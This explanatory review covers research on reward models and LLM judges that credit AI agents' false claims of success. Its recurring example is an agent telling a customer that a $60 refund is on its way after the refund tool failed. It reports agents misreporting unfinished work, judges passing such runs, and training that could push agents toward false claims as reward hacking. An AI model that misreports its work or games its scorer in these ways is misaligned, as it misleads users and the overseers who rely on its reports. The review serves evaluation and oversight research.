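# Reward models and LLM judges that favor stated success over admitted failure

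## What do reward models and LLM judges see, and what would count as bias?

Reward models and LLM judges are programs that score the output of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Both are usually built from a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use the scores to compare systems, choose among several attempts at a task, train new models and monitor systems already in use. Human judgment remains the usual standard for grading, but it is slow and expensive, and human graders often disagree (You, Cai and colleagues, *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, 2026).

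Reward models and LLM judges may give more credit to an AI system that reports its work as finished than to one that admits it did not finish, even when the underlying work is the same. Whether this is a bias depends on what we can fairly expect of a scorer, which depends on what the scorer can see.

### A failed refund and two reports of it

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as looking up a record or sending a payment, as well as writing text. Suppose an online shop uses one for customer service, and a customer who has sent back a $60 kettle wants a refund. The agent finds the order, confirms that the kettle has reached the warehouse and calls the shop's refund tool. The tool returns an error because the customer's card has expired. The agent tries again, gets the same error and ends the conversation.

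The trajectory is the full record of this run, including the agent's actions, the results that came back and every message. The final report is the closing message, in which the agent tells the customer what it did. The environment state is what is true once the run is over. Here, the shop's database contains no refund. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction using a flight booking. An agent may end by announcing that it booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

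Suppose the agent falsely closes with "Your refund of $60 is on its way and should reach your card within five days." It could instead have written "I couldn't issue your refund, because your card has expired. Please send us new card details." Either message could end the same run. A customer who gets the false one waits for money that nobody has sent, not knowing that she needs to send new card details.

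A run is a true success when the agent does the task and says so, a false success when it fails but claims success, and an honest failure when it fails and admits it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, applied these categories to tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the final database with the state the task called for. Advani sorted the failed runs by searching their closing messages for typical phrases. "Successfully" or "all set" marked a false success, and "I cannot" or a handover to a human marked an honest failure. About a fifth of the failures matched both sets of phrases or neither. The honest-failure category was also somewhat too broad, because it counted closing messages such as "shall I proceed?", which don't admit failure.

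Some reports don't mention unfinished work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that review collections of files. It distinguishes admitting incomplete reading from omission, where the report neither mentions the unread files nor claims that the agent read them all.

Whether the agent did the task and whether its report is true are separate questions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, note that an agent can report unfinished work accurately and can also misdescribe work that succeeded. In one of their cases, from a real conversation with a developer, an agent edited a program whose database tables were missing and said that the tables would now exist. The agent had made the edit, but the routine behind it discarded every database command, and the developer got the same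 errors after a restart. Yang and colleagues also count a claim as unfaithful when it goes beyond what the agent's records establish, even if the claim turns out to be true. An example is an agent that tests one case and then reports a fix for all users.

### How a reward model turns choices into a score

A reward model learns from preference data: pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a rater chose. The rater may be a person or another model, and in the latter case the labels are AI feedback. From many such choices the reward model learns to give any single response a number. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives in this form:

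$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it. The sign $\succ$ means "preferred to", so the left side is the probability that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. The function $r$ gives each response a numerical reward. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two rewards, $z$, into a probability, and $e$ is about 2.718. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%.

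Training makes the rewards fit the labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the loss, the quantity that training tries to shrink, for each pair as

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. If the chosen response leads by three points, the loss is about 0.05. If it trails by three points, the loss is about 3, and training changes the parameters so as to close the gap.

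These formulas use only the difference between two rewards. Adding five points to every response's reward changes nothing, so a reward of 7 does not mean that a task is 70% complete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reward model as a proxy derived from comparisons, not an absolute measure. It adds that real labels also reflect raters' fatigue, expertise and disagreements about values.

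The formulas don't include the environment state either. Suppose raters see the two refund messages side by side, without the shop's database, and mostly pick the one that promises the money. Training then teaches the reward model to score the false message above the candid one. The model is correct by the standard of its training, since it predicts what raters choose. Developers can avoid this by training on labels of right and wrong answers instead of preferences, as with the outcome reward models in the same textbook, but then someone has to establish the right answer.

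### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

An LLM judge usually needs no such training. A developer gives the model instructions and the work to be judged, and the model replies with a verdict. In the simplest format, the judge gives an absolute score. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, giving its reasoning before the number. In a pairwise format, the judge gets two responses to the same question and picks the better one. Developers can also supply a reference answer for comparison, which helps with factual questions that the judge might not be able to answer itself.

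A rubric splits the verdict into written criteria, and the judge marks each one as met or unmet. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, has 3 to 13 criteria per task. Its judge takes one criterion at a time and reads the agent's whole action history, with every screenshot, before deciding. The task's score is the weighted share of criteria that the agent met.

A judge's verdict depends heavily on what its criteria mention. Anthropic's guide includes a sample evaluation for an agent handling a refund, with a rubric for grading whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and followed the shop's policy. The false message about the kettle could score well on the first two. The sample also includes a program that checks the database for a refund with the status "processed", which would catch the false message.

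### What stays out of sight

You and colleagues write the ordinary judge as a function, $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$. Here $x$ is the work under evaluation, $C$ is any context the developer supplies, such as a rubric or a reference answer, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The judge has to decide from $x$, $C$ and its general knowledge. It can use files, database records and program output only if someone has put them into the text. A reward model is similarly limited because it scores a prompt together with a response.

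What a judge receives depends on its design. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a general-purpose judge typically gets the user's request and the system's reply, and sometimes a rubric or a reference answer. The standard templates leave out the policy the system had to follow and the tools it called. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question, although one of them gave a price range. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three separate runs, but it flagged the mistake once it also had the passages. The reply read like commendable caution, and the judge could not tell from the wording alone that the admission of ignorance was false.

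A stronger judge does not solve this. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on claims with known labels and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it does not flag. Chance is 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

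In the refund case, a judge that sees only the customer's request and the agent's false message can't detect the falsehood, because an agent that had paid the refund could have sent the same message. A judge that sees the trajectory can also see the tool's error message. But if the tool had replied "request accepted" and the bank had rejected the payment overnight, the judge could detect the failure only by checking the environment state.

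Developers could address this by checking the state every time, as test environments often do. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that developers still use judges because such checks can be expensive or slow, and some would do damage in a live system, for instance by placing a real order just to grade the agent.

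The scores have several uses, and a wrong score does different harm in each. In evaluation, it inflates an agent's reported success, so a software team may release a version that is no better than the old one. In selection, where a system makes several attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one, a false success can displace an honest failure. In training, the scores determine which behavior becomes more frequent. In monitoring, nobody looks again at a run that passes, so the kettle's owner has to write in again.

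### When it is reasonable to believe a claim

A judge that trusts reports can still be a good judge. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It completes 80 and reports each as complete. It fails at the other 20, falsely claiming success in 10 and admitting failure in 10. The judge sees only the final reports, passes every run that ends in a claim of success, and fails the rest. It is right 90 times in 100. With nothing else to go on, no rule would do better, because 80 of the 90 claims of success are true. The agent's 80% success rate is close to the rate in Advani's collection, where 8,146 of 9,876 runs (82%) succeeded.

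Admissions of failure may deserve even more trust than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, all 21 final reports that admitted partial completion or failure were consistent with the record. The nine reports that lacked support all claimed completion. A judge that marks a task as not done after reading an admission will therefore usually be right, so the low mark alone is not evidence of bias.

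Yet the judge in the invented case passes half of the failures, and its good record depends on the agent continuing to admit the other half. Suppose the developer now trains the agent on the verdicts. The model in training is the policy, and for this policy a claim earns a pass while an admission earns a fail. If training turns the 10 admissions into claims, judged success rises from 90% to 100% and true success stays at 80%. This is reward hacking: the score goes up, and the agent is no better at what the score was supposed to measure. (How far real training goes in this direction is a matter for experiment.)

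| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 80 | 80 |
| Failures with a false claim | 10 | 20 |
| Failures with an admission | 10 | 0 |
| Judged success | 90% | 100% |
| Judge's accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| False-pass rate | 50% | 100% |
| AUROC, successes against failures | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that a judge marks as successful, here 10 of 20 before training and 20 of 20 after. The share of passes that are wrong is a different measure and looks much less alarming, at 10 of 90 before training. Quinn and colleagues argue that the false-pass rate matters more than overall accuracy, because a false pass lets a broken agent through, while a false fail only means a retry. Accuracy can also mislead. In their data, 52 of 62 test runs had failed, so a rule that always answers "fail" scores 0.839 without identifying any successes. None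 of the actual judges scored as high.

Many judges give a confidence score instead of a pass or fail, and researchers then often report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random case of one class scores higher than a random case of another, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. In the invented case, a true success outranks an admitted failure and ties with a false success, so the AUROC for true successes against the other two is 0.75 before training. After training, every run has the same score and the AUROC drops to 0.5. The choice of classes matters a great deal, because between true and false successes alone the AUROC was 0.5 even before training.

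A judge's verdict also depends on the question the developer asks. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked judges two questions about the same recorded runs of web agents. The first was whether the agent had probably succeeded, and it told judges to choose the more likely answer when the record was unclear. The second was whether the record supported success. In one setting, the agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet led the one based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 8.33 percentage points under the first question and by 1.33 under the second. When allowed to answer "unresolved", the judge did so for 23% of Claude's runs and 13% of Qwen's. Some of a judge's apparent credulity may therefore come from a prompt that forces it to guess.

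### Changing only the report

One can isolate a bias towards claims of success by holding the work fixed, changing only the report and checking whether the score changes. In the kettle case, the judge would get the same trajectory twice, including the failed refund calls, once with the false message at the end and once with the candid one. Comparing false claims of success with honest admissions of failure from ordinary runs is not enough, because the agents that admitted failure may have given up early, while those that claimed success may have done most of the job. A gap in scores could then reflect the difference in work.

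Writing such pairs takes some care, because a rewrite can change more than the intended feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a study of other features such as length and vagueness, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite each response to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so that both carried the marks of rewriting. They also collected human choices on a sample of the pairs as a baseline, because a scorer that favors a feature may only be agreeing with people.

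Whether a change in score counts as bias depends on what the record shows and what is being graded. If the record clearly shows the refund error and the judge's task is to say whether the refund went through, any gain from the false message is bias. If the record doesn't show whether the refund went through, a gain may reflect a sound inference of the kind that was right 90 times in 100, but the policy can still exploit it to raise its score without doing better work. If the score covers the whole response, including its usefulness to the customer, the candid message should score higher, and a scorer that rates the two messages equally is failing to credit that candor.

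Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, ran a test of this type on code patches, which are proposed changes to a program. The judges saw each patch alone, with the agent's own final message, or with a message by the same agent about a different problem, as a placebo. The test covered 2,100 combinations of agent and problem. The agent's message changed the acceptance rate for failed patches by −1.47, −0.49 and +0.61 percentage points for the three judges, all within the range of chance, although Li had expected it to raise the rate. The experiment rules out a large average effect in that setting, but not one of a percentage point or two. The same judges accepted many failed patches with no message, so persuasive reports cannot be the only source of false passes.

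*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports a case with a very different result, in which the judge could run its own checks and the researchers changed only a cue about the work, which did not come from the agent. Without the cue, the judge examined the real data tables, which held 300,024 and 240,124 rows, found that the agent had analyzed a made-up table of 12 rows, and scored the run 25. With a cue that the work was complete, the judge looked at the 12-row table, noted that the data seemed to be a sample, called this a minor concern and scored the run 95. It never compared the table's size with that of the real data, which was how it had found the problem without the cue. The judge had access to the real data both times, but the cue affected whether it checked them. This is a single example, and an outside assurance may well influence a judge more than an agent's own claim.

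## Do LLM judges pass agents that say they have finished?

LLM judges pass many failed runs in which the agent claims success. The number depends heavily on the judge model, and several recent judges reject good work more often than they pass failed work. The most direct evidence comes from Advani's June 2026 workshop paper, which compares how judges score true successes, false successes and honest failures. This is a single paper, newer judge models have since come out, and parts of it support weaker conclusions than Advani draws.

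### False successes in customer service

Advani collected 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench. In these runs, agents built on eight model families handled simulated requests to an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, which the search for typical closing phrases sorted into 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.

*GAUGE* (2026) describes a run from the same benchmark in which a customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple shirt in size S. The agent got 12 of 13 tool calls right and reported "Both modifications have been completed successfully", but one order never changed. An LLM judge gave the conversation 7 out of 7, and a panel of people gave it 5.5. In a similar airline case, a judge based on GPT-5.4 noticed the problem and gave 1 out of 7.

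The rate of false success varied widely between agents. The agent based on GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures, and the one based on Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. False successes made up 45% of failures at the airline and 47% at the shop, but only 3% at the telecoms company, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. Such checks may reduce false claims, but only one domain had them, so Advani could not rule out other explanations.

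A human annotator classified 200 failed runs and agreed with 92 of 100 false-success labels and 91 of 100 honest-failure labels. GPT-5, given the same definitions, agreed with the annotator 83.5% of the time. The sample left out the ambiguous runs, so it doesn't show how many false successes the phrase search missed.

### Five judges, five prompts

For the judging test, Advani drew 295 runs, roughly a third of them true successes, a third false successes and a third honest failures. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each worked under five prompts:

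- the whole run, with a plain question about whether the agent completed the task
- the run without the agent's closing message
- the whole run, with a checklist of five points such as whether the tool results showed errors
- only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results, with none of the agent's prose
- the whole run, with an instruction to go through it turn by turn

Three of the judges also got a sixth prompt that included the benchmark's own task specification and its list of expected actions.

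A judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. Advani converted each decision and its confidence into a failure score. A run judged complete with confidence 0.9 scores 0.1, and a run judged incomplete with the same confidence scores 0.9.

No judge was good at telling false successes from true ones. Across the 25 combinations of judge and prompt, the AUROC ranged from 0.458 to 0.640, where 0.5 is chance. Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, when judging without the closing message. With about 100 runs in each class, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.04, so most of these results are hard to distinguish from guessing.

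Advani concludes that the judges had the information they needed and failed to use it, because Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632 with the full task specification and 0.640 without it. But the two prompts also differ in whether they include the closing message, which the specification prompt shows and the other hides. When both prompts show the closing message, adding the specification raises Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.632. GPT-4o's score also rose slightly, from 0.488 to 0.529, and Llama's did not. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they don't show that the specification was useless.

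Hiding the closing message from the judges raised AUROC for four of the five, by at most 0.076. Judging turn by turn made no consistent difference, although Mohammadi (2026) found in *trajectory-judge* that telling a judge to check each step helped it find faults in simulated support runs. Advani did not test the kind of induced rubrics that Quinn and colleagues study.

### Comparing two kinds of failure

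Advani also compared false successes with honest failures. The AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30 in all 25 combinations. An AUROC of 0.18 means that the judge rated the honest failure as worse than the false success in 82% of pairs, counting each tie as half.

The agent did not do the task in either the admitted failures or the false successes. An ideal judge of completion would therefore give all these runs the same high failure score, and its AUROC would be 0.5. An AUROC of 1 would mean that the judge always rated the admitted failures as more complete than the false successes, which would also be a mistake. Advani therefore overstates the result by describing the judges as anti-correlated with the truth on this comparison.

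The low figures do show that, among runs that all failed, the judges gave more credit to agents that claimed success than to agents that admitted failure. An admitted failure should get a high failure score, so the judges' error was their leniency towards the false claims.

Advani attributes the bias to confident closing language. GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3-70B, acting as judges, gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower to runs with phrases that claim completion than to runs with phrases that admit failure. The gap was still 0.25 to 0.36 after Advani removed explicit failure markers from the honest set. But this is a correlation, and the comparison seems to pool successful and failed runs. Many true successes also contain phrases such as "has been processed", so even a perfect judge would give a lower average failure score to the runs that claim completion.

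Wording can't be the whole cause. The range of 0.18 to 0.30 includes the prompt that hides the agent's closing message and the prompt that hides all of its prose. With either prompt, the judges could not read the closing admission, yet they still rated the honest failures as more failed. The work itself probably differs between the two groups. An agent that hands the customer over to a human, or stops to ask "shall I proceed?", leaves the job visibly unfinished, whereas the T-shirt agent had made nearly every change.

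### When only the closing message changes

A preliminary test in the appendix comes closer to isolating the effect of wording because it holds the work fixed. Advani took 50 honest failures and had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages to report success confidently. Among the 45 runs with an explicit admission of failure, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 as judges each changed their verdict on 11, or 24%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 39%.

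The rewrite removed an admission of failure and added a claim of success, and either change could have caused the effect. Li's experiment used the code patch alone as its baseline, and adding the agent's own final message did not measurably raise the acceptance rate of failed patches. Both results would make sense if judges penalize admissions of failure more than they reward claims of success. But the experiments differ in other ways, and neither separates the two effects.

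In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), two web agents had nearly equal true success rates. One narrated its work confidently, and two judges overestimated its success rate by about 20 points.

### A word counter against the best judge

Advani also trained simple detectors to tell false successes from true ones. The main one counts words and pairs of words, gives rarer ones more weight and passes the result to a set of decision trees. Its most useful clues included "has been", "successfully" and "refund of". It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data, compared with 0.64 for the best judge. It takes about a millisecond per run, while a call to an LLM judge takes about four seconds.

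Advani reports that a reviewer who can look at only the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 72% of the false successes with the detector and 13% with the best judge. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the two figures come from different mixes of runs.

The published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test set, so flagging 10% of the runs could catch them all. They made up about 45% of the judge's test set, so flagging 10% could catch at most 22% of them (20 of 90 in a set of 200 runs). The judge caught 13%, more than half of that maximum. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of false successes, and by that measure the detector is still clearly better, though not five times better.

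The labelling rule may also help the detector. Every false success has a phrase of completion in its closing message, but a true success need not, so the phrase itself helps tell them apart. Advani checked for this by training on everything except the closing message. The AUROC was 0.924, compared with 0.934 from the closing message alone, which suggests that the rest of the run contains much of the information needed to tell false successes from true ones. Both figures appear to come from a random split of the data, which can put runs of the same task in both the training and test sets.

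The detector also needs training examples from the domain where it will be used. It averaged 0.67 when trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the other way round. Half of the runs it flagged at the 10% rate were false alarms. Advani recommends it only for choosing which runs a person should look at.

### The AppWorld replication

AppWorld is a benchmark in which coding agents carry out errands in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" into a database field, so Advani could record its claim without interpreting prose. In 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, agents claimed success in 1,425 (76%) and admitted failure in 454. The agents used older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani kept only the two agent designs that ever reported a failure. Within those limits, the data confirm that false success is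 common and not a product of the phrase search.

The figures for judges and detectors in AppWorld measure different things from those in tau2-bench. Advani gave three judges the sequences of app calls from 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. The best AUROC was 0.537, from GPT-4o. Every run in the sample had failed, so 0.5 is again the ideal for a judge of completion, and 0.537 is close to it. The detector scored 0.95 on AppWorld data. Advani presents the difference as a failure of the judges, but the detector had learned from labelled examples to separate claimed success from admitted failure, which nobody had asked the judges to do.

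In AppWorld, Sonnet 4.5 did give false successes more credit, with an AUROC between 0.27 and 0.37, even though it saw no closing message. Advani suggests that judges take a long sequence of calls as a sign of completion. That explanation fits poorly with the easiest tasks, where false successes averaged 23 calls and honest failures averaged 37.

### Which way other judges err

Early LLM judges mostly erred towards approval. *Judging the Judges* (2024) treats a judge as giving the right verdict with some probability and otherwise answering "correct" with probability $P_+$. A $P_+$ above 0.5 indicates leniency. The estimated $P_+$ was 0.69 for GPT-4 and between 0.82 and 0.99 for four of the five other models. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges checked feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The judges recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the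 invalid feedback.

With a newer model, a judge can become more likely to reject a successful run than to pass a failed one. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran an existing judge for web agents, which sees the screenshots and the agent's final answer, with two models. With GPT-4o, the judge passed 45% of the failed runs and rejected 24% of the successful ones. With GPT-5.2, it passed 10% and rejected 44%. On a second set of runs, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 lowered the false-pass rate from 60% to 28% and raised the wrong-rejection rate from 12% to 18%.

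The human labels behind such rates are also imperfect. On the second set, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts after reading a more careful judge's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on recordings of people working at a computer. It created failures by pairing a recording with the instruction for a closely related task. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected valid recordings more often than they accepted invalid ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 made both errors about equally often. Some open models accepted about half or more of the invalid recordings. The recordings contain no final report claiming success, so belief in such a claim can't explain these models' leniency.

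Li's test is the closest to Advani's among those using judge models from late 2026. It used runs by two customer-service agents in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed runs. GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% of them, but it is hardly a good judge here, since it also rejected 79% of the successful runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell in between. One of the four judges penalized a procedural habit that the benchmark ignores, which was enough to reverse a nine-point gap between the two agents.

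| Judge model | What it judged | Failures passed | Successes rejected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Web agents | 45% | 24% | Rosset and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2, same judge design | Web agents | 10% | 44% | Rosset and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Recordings of people | 10% | 28% | Lù and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Recordings of people | 10% | 34% | Lù and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recordings of people | 25% | 23% | Lù and colleagues |
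| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | Recordings of people | 48% | 23% | Lù and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Recordings of people | 72% | 30% | Lù and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Sol | Customer-service agents | 7% | 79% | Li |

Rates from different sources are not directly comparable because the runs differ in difficulty. The figures from Lù and colleagues come from their harder subset, with judges that could use tools to look through the recording.

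The same model can also err in different directions on different material. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had people label 931 runs of phone agents and looked for cases that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5 mini, which was lenient in Li's test, 30 of these shared errors were wrong rejections and 18 were false passes. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 7 were wrong rejections and 71 were false passes. Qwen mostly overlooked a condition in the task, such as that the car park had to be the nearest one, or accepted partial work.

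Wang and colleagues also tried adding the agent's own reasoning to the screenshots. GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.8% and Qwen's stayed at 83.8%, so on ordinary runs the agent's reasoning did not lower average accuracy.

In *VeriCUA* (2026), plain judges also passed 15% to 28% of failed runs and rejected 25% to 40% of successful ones across three test environments for phone and computer agents.

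In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), several recent judges scored well above Advani's ceiling of 0.65, with AUROCs of about 0.9 on 292 expert-labeled runs of web agents. That test compares successes with all failures, including those in which the agent went in circles or gave up. Advani's comparison includes only failures that end in a claim of success, which are probably harder to catch. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from better judges, because none of these studies tested the late-2026 models on Advani's sample.

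Better agents may also produce failures that are harder to spot. Li found that judges accepted more of the failed patches from more capable coding agents, even after allowing for differences between tasks. The pattern held for three judges in a follow-up with eight agent configurations.

Judges can also defer to a claim of failure. In a case from *Grounded but Not Immune*, a judge examined a database and found strong evidence that an agent had moved the customer records correctly. The agent had not admitted failure, but the judge had also read a statement that an expert had verified the run as a failure. It deferred to the expert and marked the run as failed, with a confidence of 0.7.

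### Learned success detectors in robotics

Robotics researchers have a similar problem. They often use a vision-language model, which takes in text along with images or video, to judge from a recording whether a robot completed its task. The verdict can then serve as a reward in training. The robot writes no final report, so any leniency must come from how the model interprets the recording.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. Detectors did well when success depended on which object had moved and poorly when it depended on contact, such as whether a part was fully inserted. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks.

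One source contained only failures, 30 staged episodes in a kitchen. GPT-4o recognized 16 of them, and Gemini 3 Flash recognized 12 in one run and 17 in another. RoboReward-8B, a model built to supply rewards for robots, recognized none. RoboFAC-7B recognized all 30, but it also labelled 28 of 30 successes from another source as failures. Not all robotics detectors are biased towards reporting success, since RoboFAC-7B and one other detector label almost everything a failure.

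Navasardyan and colleagues nonetheless report a bias towards success when the evidence is ambiguous. They base this on the reasoning of one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, which often identified the uncertain point and then answered "success" anyway. After one failed attempt at stacking, its reasoning ended "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another episode, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. They examined only a small share of the errors, without a fixed protocol, and say that this analysis has no statistical support.

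The reasoning behind wrong answers averaged 1,868 characters, compared with 1,464 for right answers, so too little deliberation does not explain the mistakes.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behavior, finds that when verdicts take fewer resources and are more frequent, a high score generally reveals less about the task. Programmed checks can also be wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed robot episodes in which about a quarter involved a success condition that the instruction did not mention or that conflicted with it. In such cases, a judge that passes a run the benchmark failed may be right.

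## Do reward models and judges mark down uncertain wording?

Most of the reward models and LLM judges that researchers have tested score an answer lower when it expresses doubt, even if the answer itself stays the same. The effect is strong in reward models. In judges, it varies with the model and with whether the judge grades one answer or compares two. The experiments mostly use short factual questions because researchers can change the wording of the answers without changing their content. They don't include agents admitting that they left work undone, which is different from expressing doubt about a fact.

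### A penalty for doubt and no bonus for certainty

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", each with a reply that consisted only of an opening phrase, such as "I think it's". Plain openings, which expressed neither certainty nor doubt, averaged a score of 4.03. Strengtheners such as "I'm certain" averaged 0.82, and weakeners such as "I'm not sure" averaged −1.86.

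Replies with a strengthener, a phrase expressing certainty, scored about 3.2 points lower than plain statements, and those with a weakener, a phrase expressing doubt, scored about 5.9 points lower. The replies contained no answer, so correctness could not have influenced the scores. However, users don't receive fragments like "I think it's" on their own, and a reward model trained on whole responses may score them erratically.

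Readers take a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with the opening words of an AI system's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on the system nearly 90% of the time when the wording expressed certainty, and just as often when it was a plain statement. When the wording expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A false "Your refund is on its way" can therefore convince a customer without the word "certainly."

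Zhou and colleagues also examined the preference data behind the reward model. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

They conclude that raters have a bias against uncertainty, but the labels alone can't establish that. The two texts in a pair differ in many ways, and doubt often accompanies a worse answer. When the same researchers put multiple-choice questions to nine language models, answers with weakeners were right 32% of the time and answers with strengtheners 53%. A rater who rejects hedged texts may simply be picking the better ones. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an analysis of six widely used preference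 datasets, also found that raters disfavored uncertainty. They disfavored follow-up questions as well, which matters for agents that stop to ask before they act. (Other experiments with people have given different results, for reasons that belong with the question of where the bias comes from.)

### The same answer with a high or low confidence score

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, held the answer fixed and varied only a number attached to it. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts with a chosen and a rejected response to each. They added an instruction that asks for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and put a line such as "Confidence: 9" at the end of the response. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10 and low scores were random numbers from 0 to 3. There were four conditions:

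- the original pairs, with no confidence scores
- the chosen response with a low score against the rejected response with a high one
- the chosen response twice, once with a high score and once with a low one
- the rejected response twice, again with a high score and a low one

The reward models mostly preferred the chosen response in the original pairs. They preferred the rejected response much more often when it carried the high confidence score. In the last two conditions, where only the confidence score differed, they consistently favored the high score, whether the response was good or bad.

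The result for rejected responses matters most, because a good scorer should prefer the low confidence number for those responses. But "rejected" only means worse than the alternative, and some rejected responses are presumably correct, so a confidence of 9 is not always an overclaim.

The bias appeared in ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model, and in Tulu-2-DPO-7B, which was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but one can still derive a reward by comparing the probability the trained policy gives a response with the probability the starting model gives it.

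### Hedged answers in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, begin by saying how an unbiased reward model should rank answers, provided that it is competent at the task:

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

Here $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $U$ an added expression of uncertainty. On this view, a reward model can rightly score a hedged correct answer below a direct one, since the direct answer is more useful. It is wrong to score a hedged correct answer below a direct incorrect one, or to lower an incorrect answer's score because it hedges.

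One study tested five reward models on questions from four benchmarks, covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer began with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Correct answers outscored direct incorrect ones less often when the correct answer was hedged. The drop ranged from 9.4 to 30.6 percentage points across the models and averaged 22.6.

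One of the five, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led a standard leaderboard for reward models at the time. On the mathematics questions, it preferred the hedged correct answer to the direct incorrect one in only 26.5% of cases. Between two versions of the same incorrect answer, it preferred the hedged one in 0.7% of cases. Results for other combinations were less extreme, and a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI preferred hedged incorrect answers in 62.6% of cases on one benchmark.

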